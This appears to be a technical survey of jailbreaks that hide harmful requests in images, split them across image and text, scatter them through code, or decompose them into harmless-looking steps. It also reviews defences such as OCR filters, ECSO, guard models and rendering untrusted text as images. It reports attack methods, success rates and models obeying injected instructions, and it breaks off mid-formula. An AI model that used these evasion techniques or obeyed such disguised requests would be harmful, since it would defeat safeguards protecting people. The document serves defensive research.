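# Defences against jailbreaks hidden in images or split into harmless-looking steps

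## How the attacks work and what a defence must achieve

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Companies that offer VLMs to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with weapons, and usually add separate filtering software. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety rules forbid. Many jailbreaks rely on argument or role-play in the typed prompt. In the attacks covered here, the attacker instead puts the harmful request where a safeguard does not cover it, such as inside an image, or splits it into parts that each look harmless. Defences range from software that transcribes the text in images to monitors that track a user's earlier requests. Nearly all of them require extra computing, delay responses, or lead to refusals for people who meant no harm.

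### How a picture reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts, which *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) calls a visual module, a connector and a textual module. The visual module is an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors (lists of numbers). The connector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The textual module is the language model, usually one already trained on text alone, and it writes the answer.

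*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the numbers for Gemma 3, a Google model. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of squares, each 14 by 14 pixels. It produces one vector per square, 4,096 in all. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring squares reduces the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 vectors. A matrix multiplication then brings each vector to the width of the language model's word vectors, and all 256 go into the prompt. Engineers call these vectors visual tokens, after the tokens (words and pieces of words) into which a language model splits text.

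Other models differ in detail, but the outcome for safety is the same because image information still enters the language model's context alongside text. In Qwen3-VL, a small network merges each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), and the model also feeds visual information into the first three layers of the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the image vectors in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL as "simply put in the context of the language model", like the vector of any other token. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) explains that the newer Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed text and images, instead of having vision added to a finished text model, but its visual tokens still enter the stream of language tokens.

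A text filter cannot read a question written in an image, and the model can answer that question without first converting it to text. The filter receives only what the user typed, which may be no more than a polite request to look at the picture. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on guard models, which are separate models that label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Guards that take only text blocked exactly 0% of the harmful requests that arrived as images. When given transcriptions, they blocked 67–90%, which suggests that they had missed the requests mainly because they could not read them.

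The model's refusal training has a related gap. Gong and colleagues argue that the connector aligns visual vectors with words in meaning but not in safety, so a picture of a forbidden question is close enough to the typed version for the model to understand it, but not close enough to trigger the refusal learned from text. This is plausible given how some of these models were trained. MiniGPT-4's developers, for example, trained only the connector, so the language model in MiniGPT-4, which *FigStep* tested, was never trained to refuse requests shown as images.

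### Four forms of attack

In a **text-in-image attack**, also called a typographic attack, the attacker writes the harmful request inside an image. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) gives a plain example, an image containing the words "How do I build a bomb?" The typed prompt that accompanies the image can be neutral. Because the image contains the full request in ordinary language, any tool that transcribes the image will recover the request.

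A **cross-modal split** is harder to defend against because the image and text each look harmless and only the pair is harmful. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a small machine with hundred-dollar bills coming out of it, paired with the phrase "look like a million bucks". The machine might be a banknote counter and the phrase is a compliment, but together they suggest counterfeiting. (In this test set the phrase appears over the photograph, as in a meme, but the same pair could arrive as a picture and a typed line.) Transcribing the text doesn't help much, since the transcript is a harmless idiom. A defence has to work out what the image and text mean together, and current models are poor at this. Six open models described the picture and the words adequately in at least 87.5% of cases, but explained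 why the combination was harmful in only 52–76%. One model described both parts of the money-machine example correctly, then labelled the pair benign.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) has a notation for the difference between cross-modal splits and text-in-image attacks. A cross-modal split is S<sub>t</sub>S<sub>i</sub> → U, meaning that safe text and a safe image lead to an unsafe output. A text-in-image attack is S<sub>t</sub>U<sub>i</sub> → U, because the image is unsafe on its own.

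In a **reconstruction attack**, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces, scatters them through one prompt and asks the model to reassemble them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that hides the pieces in computer code. In a harmless example, one function in a long program returns "how do I", another "bake" and a third "bread", and the prompt asks the model to join the pieces and answer. No single line looks harmful, even though the prompt contains the whole request.

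This trick also makes the model's answers worse, because the model has to solve puzzles while doing the task. Cunningham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. These losses offer defenders little reassurance, because the gap between the two results suggests that a patient attacker can probably find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

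A **decomposition attack** breaks a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and the attacker combines the answers. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its individual functions can be innocent (backup programs encrypt files too), so a user can ask for them in separate conversations and assemble them without the model, and no prompt contains the harmful request in any form and no reply breaks a rule.

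Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) automated the procedure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. An attacking language model writes a batch of subquestions, sends them to the target model and saves the useful part of each answer in a file of notes. It uses the notes to write the next batch, and after a fixed number of rounds it answers the original question from the notes alone. A guard model checked every question and reply. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, on biology questions, the guard raised an average of 0.34 flags per decomposition attack, so most of these attacks raised none, even though each typically took six interactions. A conventional jailbreak method averaged 1.15 flags per attack.

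The attacker can also send the pieces to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies a variant in which the attacker gives the difficult but innocent part of a task to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but malicious part to a weak model that doesn't. For example, the strong model behaves exactly as its developer intended when it writes a secure program, and the weak model then edits a security hole into it.

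In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split 253 harmful tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) into about six steps each. They showed the steps to three guard models one at a time, without the parent task, and the guards labelled about 97% of the steps benign. These labels are hardly errors, since the researchers designed each step to be benign in isolation. A better guard that also saw only one step at a time would return much the same labels.

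Research on these attacks is recent. Earlier image jailbreaks mostly used numerical optimisation to alter pixels, which text-in-image attacks made unnecessary. In September 2023, OpenAI's system card recorded both screenshot jailbreaks and prompts whose text and image were each harmless on their own. *FigStep* followed in November. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced an early benchmark for attacks split between text and image. Decomposition dates back to July 2023, when *LLM Censorship* described the idea as "mosaic prompts". Jones and colleagues (June 2024) and Glukhov and colleagues (July 2024) gave the first formal accounts with experiments. By November 2025, the method was being used in real attacks. Kothamasu and colleagues cite an espionage campaign whose operators split a cyberattack into subtasks for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

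### Where a defence can stand

Developers can place a defence at four points. A filter or guard can inspect the input before it reaches the model. The model itself can be changed by safety fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered. A guard can check the reply, alone or together with the request. An exchange classifier is a guard that judges both together while the model is still writing. Finally, a monitor can keep a history of requests. A defence that judges each request alone is called stateless, and one that also uses earlier requests is called stateful.

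Published schemes classify defences differently. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses four levels: input, encoder, generator and output. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) separates defences outside the model from those inside it, and the inside group includes methods that adjust the model's word choices during generation. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides defences into perception, generation and parameter layers. None of these schemes has a separate level for the history of requests, which is an omission because a decomposition attack spread over separate conversations is visible only there.

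The table below lists the attack forms that a defence at each position can detect in principle. OCR (optical character recognition) is software that turns text in an image into characters.

| Position | Text in an image | Cross-modal split | Reconstruction | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on typed text | No | No | Yes | No |
| Filter on typed text plus OCR | Yes | Only if the image half is text | Yes | No |
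| Guard on image and prompt together | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only steps in the same conversation |
| Check on the reply alone | Yes, unless the reply is in disguise | Only if the reply is harmful by itself | Yes, unless the reply is in disguise | No |
| Exchange classifier | Yes | Yes, if it also receives the image | Yes | Only steps in the same conversation |
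| History of one account | No gain | No gain | No gain | Yes, if every step comes from that account |
| History across accounts | No gain | No gain | No gain | Yes, if every step goes to that provider |

A "yes" means that a detector at that position could in principle catch the attack because the necessary information is present, but it may still miss it. Zhang and colleagues found that guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text but only 43.4% of the same requests inside a code-completion exercise, although the guards had the full text in both cases.

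Checking the model's reply doesn't depend on how the request got in, but attackers can evade the check by having the model disguise its reply. Cunningham and colleagues saw attackers get models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looks innocent unless it is read alongside the prompt that set up the code. Checking past requests can fail because the record is incomplete. Kothamasu and colleagues note that an attacker can open several accounts or use different models for different steps, and if one of those models runs on the attacker's own computer, no company has a record of that step.

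### What the measures mean

The **attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful tasks, that succeed. The rate means little without the criterion for success, which varies. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it earns at least half the marks that an unguarded model would earn on the same question, and call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" only if it draws harmful answers to more than five of eight questions. Jia and colleagues prefer separate scores for how harmful a reply is, how well it fits the request and how much detail it gives.

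A second choice is whether to average over attacks. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 10 of 100 harmful tasks, and on different ones. The average ASR is 10%, but an attacker who can try all three gets through on 30 tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a task as broken if any attack in their collection breaks it:

$$ASR_{ens} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\max_{a \in A} s_a(b)$$

Here *B* is the set of tasks, *A* is the set of attacks, and *s<sub>a</sub>(b)* is 1 if attack *a* succeeds on task *b* and 0 otherwise. With eleven attacks, this rate was about four times the average.

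For decomposition the usual ASR fails altogether. If success means a forbidden reply, an attack made of permitted replies scores zero even when the attacker ends up with everything they wanted. Glukhov and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure what the attacker learns. Take a multiple-choice question with a dangerous correct answer, and let *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that the attacker's model gives that answer before and after the attack. The leakage is

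$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The factor in front of the logarithm keeps trivial gains from counting as large ones. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so the logarithm is the same, but the leakage is about 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

The **false positive rate (FPR)** is the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly flags. **Over-refusal** is refusal of harmless requests by the model itself. The two look the same to the user, but a builder must distinguish them because loosening a guard does not reduce the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the two models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused 25.8% and 59.8% of prompts with no guard in place. Such rates depend strongly on the sample, and would be far lower on ordinary traffic, where few requests look suspicious.

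An **adaptive attacker** knows or probes the defence and changes the attack to get past it. Stopping such an attacker is a much harder test for a defence than stopping attacks that already existed. For example, after considering OCR as a defence against *FigStep*, Gong and colleagues made variants of their own attack images to evade it.

### Why false alarms set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the builder chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks.

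Take a service with 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. The figure of 100 is an assumption. A detector catches 90% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. It raises 90 true alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 requests, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Catching every attack would add only ten true alarms, so the proportion of alarms that are real would barely change. Halving the false positive rate would remove 5,000 false alarms. For half of all alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

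So builders tend to decide first how many false alarms the service can tolerate, set the threshold to match, and then measure how many attacks the detector still catches. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their exchange classifier. They set the threshold at a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, before paying people to attack the system. Their final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while its predecessor had refused 0.38%, a rate they say limited its use. On the service in the example, those rates would mean 5,000 and 38,000 flags a day. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the share of all requests that a detector flags is a fair estimate of its FPR, and a company can measure it without labelling any requests.

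How often a service can flag requests depends on what happens to them next. It can flag many if they only go to a more careful and more expensive check. In one of Anthropic's designs, about 10% of traffic went on to a second classifier, which would mean a million requests a day for the service considered here. Refusing 10% of requests would be unacceptable, and closing accounts calls for still more caution. At an FPR of 0.1%, and if errors are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so a rule that bans users after a single flag would eventually ban most regular customers.

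## Extracting and checking the text inside images

A service that already filters typed prompts can extend the filter to images by first transcribing them with ordinary OCR, the software that makes scanned documents searchable. The filter can stay as it is. In *Blind, Not Weak*, text-only guards caught most of the requests they had missed as images once those images were transcribed.

### How an OCR scan works

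A typical scan has five steps:

1. A detection network finds the regions of the image that contain text and draws a box around each line.
2. A recognition network turns the contents of each box into characters, usually with a confidence score.
3. Software sorts the lines into reading order. This is easy for a screenshot of one paragraph, but on a page with two columns a simple top-to-bottom sort mixes the columns and makes nonsense of both.
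4. The service joins the transcript to the typed prompt.
5. A text filter judges the combined text. If it raises no alarm, the original image and prompt go on to the VLM.

*Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) uses a pipeline of this kind to check whether questions about images rest on false premises. An open OCR system, PP-OCRv5, produces an ordered list of lines, and a text-only language model receives the list and the question. *TYPO* (2026) combines another open OCR tool, EasyOCR, with the guard model Llama Guard, but it scans AI-generated images, not images that users upload.

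Step 4 matters because a fragment can be harmless by itself. Suppose an image contains only the words "a bomb", and the typed prompt is "How do I build the thing named in the picture?" The words in the image could come from a history worksheet, and the question could be about a birdhouse, so there is no good reason for a filter that checks them separately to block either one. If a message contains several images, their transcripts all belong in the same text. Labelling each transcript with its image also helps, since the typed prompt may refer to the images by position.

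A list of forbidden words is a poor choice for step 5. In *DIVA* (2026), EasyOCR found the harmful keyword in every test image, so a keyword filter would have caught them all. But the keywords were words like "beat", "steal" and "gun", which also appear on film posters and news pages. *DIVA* concludes that a useful scan would have to weigh the extracted text, the picture and the prompt together. A language model that judges the joined text has the extracted text and the prompt, but not the picture.

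Sending the transcript only to the filter is safer than also giving it to the VLM to help it read the image. When the image comes from a third party, it can contain injected instructions, which are commands planted in a document or web page for the model to obey in place of the user's, and the transcript can make the model more likely to follow them. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) compared three ways of delivering the same 89 sources. Models carried out the injected command in 71.0% of cases when the source arrived as text, 41.8% when it arrived as an OCR transcript, and 1.1% when it arrived as an image of the page.

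### Delay, misreadings and false alarms

OCR adds to the filter's running time. The VLM has to wait for both, unless the service starts it immediately and withholds the reply until the filter has finished. A short search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found few measurements of a complete OCR-plus-filter scan, and none that gave the catch rate, FPR and delay for jailbreaks in uploaded images, so this section relies on figures from related tasks.

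The nearest comparison of delays comes from medicine. *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tested a dedicated OCR model and a large multimodal model on finding patient details printed into medical images. On clear text, the OCR model was about as accurate and cut the delay by up to 70%. On complex or partly hidden text, the multimodal model was slightly more accurate but took 20–40% longer. The study suggests combining them, using the multimodal model to check only the lines where the OCR model has low confidence. A safety scan could do the same, but it would not recheck lines that the detection network missed, because those lines would have no confidence score.

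Text-extraction software is more likely to misread photographs than screenshots because of glare, creases and odd angles, and even more likely to misread handwriting, where letters join and vary. (The search found no error rates for handwriting in a safety scan.) *Beyond Blind Compliance* adds that a text-only judge cannot inspect blurred or covered areas, the page layout, or anything else missing from the transcript.

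General VLMs seem to judge text better than pictures of text, which favours transcribing a screenshot with OCR before checking it for attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested detectors on instructions injected into web pages and scored them by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 83.2 on its best text version of the pages and 78.7 on screenshots, where it also flagged 28% of the harmless pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 73.9 to 64.8, and GPT-5.4 nano from 78.4 to 37.5. BrowseSafe-Guard, a specialised detector, did much better, with an F1 of 93.3. It flagged 6.1% of the harmless pages, and its reported accuracy implies that it caught about 93% of the attacks. The gain from real OCR is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since text taken from a web page is cleaner than a transcript of a photograph.

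Even the best false positive rate (FPR) in that comparison is high for a filter that blocks requests. *SnapGuard* (2026), another detector of injected instructions in screenshots, was designed around an FPR of 5%. At that rate, if errors are independent, an agent that looks at 20 harmless screenshots during a task would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Catch rates measured at a 5% FPR are also little help in predicting how many attacks a detector would catch for a service that can tolerate an FPR of only 0.1%.

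Blocking every image that contains text is also impractical. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) cites a finding that half of the images in LAION-2B, a very large collection of web images, contain text. Yet a detector can learn roughly this rule without its builders noticing, because test sets often pair attacks made of rendered text with harmless ordinary photographs. A detector that treats all rendered text as suspicious will score well on such a set.

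In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a control test for this. They took harmful requests from *FigStep*, already rendered as images, varied the font, size and colour, and covered parts of the text. For the harmless half, they rendered prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous, in the same style and applied the same changes. Each half had 250 images. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful input higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

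When the harmless half of the test was ordinary pictures, the detector JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.83, and two versions of HiddenDetect had 0.81 and 0.97. When the harmless half was rendered text, JailDAM fell to 0.54 and the two versions of HiddenDetect to 0.17 and 0.59. Guessing would score 0.5, so a score of 0.17 means that the detector usually rated the harmless questions as more suspicious than the harmful ones. SelfGuard, the researchers' own detector, stayed at 0.998, but AUROC does not show how well a detector works at the particular threshold it would need in deployment. In a separate test, SelfGuard flagged 18% of harmless requests that contained alarming words. Anyone buying or building an image filter should also test it against harmless rendered text, because a high score against ordinary pictures alone gives almost no information.

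### Answering from a description of the image

A transcript covers only the words in a picture. Another approach has the VLM put the whole picture into words and then answer from those words, so that the refusal training it received as a text model applies again. The best-known version is ECSO (short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On"), by Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. It needs no extra training and no second model:

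1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. The same VLM receives its answer back and judges whether it is harmful. If not, the user gets the answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the VLM describes the image in words, with the user's question in view.
4. The VLM answers the question again from the description alone, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The method rests on two observations. Gou and colleagues gave five VLMs malicious typed questions paired with irrelevant, harmless pictures. Four of the models gave harmless replies only about 20% of the time, but without the pictures, all five did so almost every time. So the pictures seemed to suppress refusals that the models were still able to make. The models were also much better at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding them. Two of the five classified more than 95% of 1,000 answers correctly, and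 the image made little difference to this judgement.

Removing the image in step 4 is essential. When Gou and colleagues kept the image with the description, the share of harmless replies to the malicious typed questions fell from 91.8% to 85.6%, and the drop was larger when the harmful content was in the image.

Describing an image in a sentence or two loses visual detail. The description cannot hold every position, colour, face and number in a photograph, which is why step 3 includes the question. In one example, the question depended on where two elephants stood. The model answered correctly when the description was written with the question in view and gave their positions, but got it wrong with a general caption that left them out. Questions that need exact measurements or a close comparison of two areas would presumably suffer even with a description written for the question.

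This drawback doesn't affect most users, because steps 3 and 4 run only after an alarm. On three ordinary benchmarks, the five models raised false alarms on 0–4.6% of questions. After a false alarm, the model answers again from a description of the image, which is milder than a refusal and often good enough. Step 2, however, delays every answer, because the model has to complete its answer and then judge it before the user sees a word. The defence also depends on this judgement. If an attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, the answer may pass, and then steps 3 and 4 never run.

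### When the model reads more than the scanner

An OCR scan protects a VLM only against text that the scanner can also read. The two systems are trained differently, so one may be able to read small, rotated or faint text, or text scattered across the image, that the other can't. The scanner will then either raise an unnecessary alarm about text the VLM can't read or miss a request that it can.

Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Text* that fragmented text got past OCR-based filters and that some commercial models were far more vulnerable to it than others. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) got dispersed text past a commercial moderation service almost every time, and often past stronger guard models, in *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*. *TYPO* reports that some unusual text layouts disrupt OCR in generated images.

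Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, compared how accurately VLMs and OCR read harmful requests in images. They rendered 770 requests, wrapped in a role-play prompt, at resolutions from illegible to sharp. At moderately poor resolutions, ten VLMs transcribed 78–98% of the characters correctly, while PaddleOCR, a widely used OCR tool, transcribed 68%. PaddleOCR's transcripts may still be good enough for a filter that is itself a language model, since models in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* obeyed many commands from faulty transcripts, but a keyword filter would do worse.

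The same images also weakened the models' own refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the requests when they were typed as text, but with 42.9% when they were shown as images at the resolution where it was most vulnerable. GPT-4.1's compliance rose from 12.7% to 32.5%. At very low resolution the models could not read the request and the attack failed, and at high resolution refusals largely returned. Song and colleagues attribute this to "cognitive overload", in which the work of deciphering the text crowds out the safety check. They found that signs of harmfulness appeared in the early layers of the network for sharp images but only in later layers for degraded ones. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that small images give the model fewer visual tokens, since padding the images to the size of the sharp ones left the attack success rate about the same. However, a delayed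 signal does not prove that the two tasks compete for a limited resource, as the term "cognitive overload" implies.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, April 2026) points partly the other way. The researchers rendered 1,000 jailbreak prompts as black text on white, in twelve font sizes and under several kinds of distortion. They sent the images to four models, with the provider's separate filters switched off for the three commercial models, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each model complied. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. The distorted images all use 20-pixel text.

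| Condition | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 35.6 | 46.6 | 85.0 | 48.9 |
| Image, 6-pixel text | 0.3 | 1.2 | 15.0 | 23.9 |
| Image, 20-pixel text | 6.0 | 18.0 | 74.5 | 43.4 |
| Low contrast | 7.6 | 14.9 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Moderate blur | 5.5 | 14.9 | 73.5 | 38.3 |
| Rotated 30° | 6.1 | 8.3 | 37.7 | 24.9 |
| Heavy blur | 2.7 | 0.7 | 26.7 | 25.2 |

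Tiny text and heavy blur weakened the attack on every model. Above 10 to 12 pixels, font size made little difference. Rotation roughly halved the attack success rate for Claude, Mistral and Qwen but did not change GPT-4o's. Low contrast and moderate blur had little effect. The success rate varied more between models than between most conditions.

The two studies agree that text a model can't read can't jailbreak it, but they disagree about text that is merely hard to read. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, blur raised the ASR of a Qwen3-VL model from 8.1% to 64.9%, whereas moderate blur slightly lowered it in the April study. They also disagree about whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 is safer with typed text or with images. Differences in the prompts probably explain some of the disagreement. The April study used ready-made jailbreaks that other researchers had designed as typed text, including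 strings of characters optimised to work as exact text. On GPT-4o, the ASR of these optimised strings fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images. Builders should not conclude from the April figures that blurring every upload is a defence, because at the wrong strength it might help the attacker. It would also make images less useful for everyone.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also propose a warning signal. They used a separate network to turn each image and its original text into vectors, then measured the distance between them. The attack worked more often when the vectors were closer, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across font sizes. But a defender does not have the original text and would have to extract it with OCR, which reintroduces the gap.

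A more direct way to close the gap is to have the VLM transcribe the text itself. Song and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes the model copy out the text in the image, judge whether it is harmful, and only then respond. On Qwen3-VL this cut the ASR from about 67% to 4%. It caused no refusals on 300 harmless document images, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a refusal rate as high as 1%, ten times what a large service might accept. The replies were also twice as long, which adds delay and computation. If the image contains injected instructions, copying them out turns them back into text, the form in which models are most likely to follow them.

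### Editing the text before the model reads it

Some defences change the image and leave the request alone. The simplest finds the text by OCR and blurs it. *Dyslexify* (2025) tried this as a baseline against misleading labels, such as a note reading "pear" stuck to an apple, which can make an image classifier name the wrong object. Blurring worked better than the paper's own, more elaborate method, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed within 0.3% of the original. That change matters little for an object classifier, but blurring would stop a VLM from reading receipts, charts and road signs.

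*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tries to edit only the text that could mislead the VLM. The VLM reads the text in the image, an OCR tool locates it, and the VLM picks out the parts that might affect its answer to the user's question. Software then paints over those parts and writes in words unrelated to the question or the picture. It does this twice with different words, producing two edited images. If the VLM gives the same valid answer to both, QuISE returns that answer; otherwise, it returns the VLM's answer to the original image.

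A preliminary test on 600 attacked images supports replacing words rather than just distorting them. Two VLMs answered 57.1% of the questions correctly under attack and 88.9% on the clean originals. Changing how the misleading text looked, such as by blurring or rotating it, raised accuracy to only 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

In the main tests, QuISE corrected 68–75% of the errors the attacks caused and introduced errors in about 1% of the answers that had been right. Requiring two answers to agree protects legitimate text. If the question is about a price on a label, two different replacement words should lead to two different answers, and QuISE falls back on the original answer. The protection is incomplete, since Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80% of its normal score on tasks that require reading clean text. With a single edit and no agreement rule, it kept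 40%.

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on misleading labels, not harmful requests, and its rules suggest that it would do little against harmful requests. When an attacker types a prompt asking the model to answer the question in the picture, the harmful text is that question. Replacing it with two unrelated phrases would usually produce two different answers or a refusal. Either way, QuISE would return the reply to the original image, which is what the attacker wanted. A version for jailbreaks would have to refuse when the answers disagree, and would then refuse many honest questions about text.

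### Turning untrusted text into an image

In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, models showed low obedience to instructions in page images, which suggests a defence that does the reverse of OCR by turning text into images. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) describe such a defence, Pictionary, in *Render Before Reading*. It applies to injected instructions, which an attacker plants in an email, web page or document that the model will read for an honest user. Pictionary renders all such untrusted text as a plain black-on-white image before it reaches the model. The user's request and the developer's instructions stay as text.

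The reasoning is that models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from typed examples, and learn to treat images as things to describe. To test this, the researchers gave six VLMs two harmless but conflicting instructions at once, one typed and one in an image. For example, one instruction was to reply "HELLO" and the other was to reply "GOODBYE". The models were 2 to 300 times more likely to follow the typed one. When there was no conflict, they followed instructions in images almost perfectly, which shows they could read them.

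Against seven fixed attack templates, rendering lowered the ASR or left it unchanged for all ten models tested. Fixed templates are a weak test, so Zhang, Baroian and colleagues added three kinds of adaptive attacker. One used reinforcement learning to refine short additions to the attack text, and another was an AI agent that rewrote whole attacks in response to the victim's behaviour. The third was a group of seven human experts, who spent 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers then pooled all the attacks found and ran them against six models on simulated banking tasks. They counted a case as a success if any attack in the pool worked, which is a much stricter test of the defence than averaging across attacks.

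| Model | ASR as text (%) | ASR as image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3 | 31.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0 | 97.8 |

This is a large and useful gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The two models that were already fairly robust improved only slightly.

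The drop in performance depends on the task. On simulated customer-service tasks, success fell by about 1 to 2 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software, GPT-5.4 mini lost 10 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 9, because a single misread character can spoil a code edit, while Kimi-K2.6 lost none. Providers usually charge more for an image than for the text it replaces, but the total bill at most doubled.

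Training could also remove this protection. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions presented as images, the attack success rate of commands injected in images rose by 13 to 19 points. Developers who train models to operate computers from screenshots may unintentionally teach them to follow instructions in images too. Pictionary also doesn't help when the untrusted content is already an image.

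Pictionary does not defend against a user's own harmful request and could make it more likely to succeed, because rendering a forbidden question as a picture is what a text-in-image attacker does. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues reconcile the two findings by treating obedience and refusal as separate behaviours, both weaker for images than for text. Weaker obedience helps when a harmful command is hidden in someone else's document, but weaker refusal can let a user's harmful request through.

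## Screening the image and the prompt together

Transcription recovers the words in an image, but in a cross-modal split the image may contain no useful words. Suppose a user uploads a photograph and types, "How do I get past this?" The question is innocent if the photograph shows a level of a video game, but if it shows the alarm panel in someone else's hallway, the user may be planning a burglary. The photograph of the panel is also harmless by itself, since another user might upload it to ask how to change the battery.

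Separate checks on the photograph and the text can't classify all these cases correctly. To stop the burglar, a service would have to block either every picture of an alarm panel or every use of the phrase, and either rule would also block honest users. Adding a suspicion score for the picture to one for the text would work in this small example, but the phrase would still get the same score whichever picture came with it. The meaning of "this" depends on the picture, so a detector has to assess the picture and text together.

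### Guard models that apply a written policy

The most direct solution is a second VLM that receives the picture, the prompt and a list of rules, and outputs a verdict. Llama Guard 4, a guard model with 12 billion parameters, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe inputs, lists the categories they violate. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the categories follow a hazard list from the industry group MLCommons, and the guard accepts several images in one prompt, which its predecessor for images did not. Meta built the guard by pruning Llama 4 Scout, a general model, and fine-tuning what remained to classify content. The verdict is only a few tokens long, so the guard spends most of its time reading the input.

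*LlavaGuard* (2024) lets an operator edit the policy. Under each category, the policy lists what an image can show and what it should not, and the operator can move items between the lists. A medical service could permit photographs of wounds, for example. The training images came with a safety rating, a category and a written reason, based on annotations by human experts. But LlavaGuard is meant to moderate images and clean up image datasets. It checks the picture against the policy without using the user's question, so it would presumably pass the alarm panel whatever the user typed.

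*SingGuard* (2026) extends the editable policy to image-and-text pairs. Its default policy has 8 main areas, 27 categories and more than 80 specific risks, and an operator can shorten, extend or replace it while the guard is in service. The training data include different versions of the policy, with labels changed to match, so the guard learns to apply the policy it receives instead of memorising one.

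Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, trained a guard to reason before every verdict. They collected 123,000 examples of texts, images and text-image pairs, and had GPT-4o write the reasoning for each, in about five steps on average. After fine-tuning the guard on these, they used reinforcement learning on harder examples, some made by joining two examples and labelling the result harmful if either part was harmful. This teaches the guard to find a harmful item among harmless ones, but prepares it poorly for a cross-modal split, because two harmless examples joined together are always labelled harmless.

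The reward in the reinforcement learning depends on accuracy and length:

$$r = \frac{r_{\text{safety}} - 1}{\min(l, \beta)^2}$$

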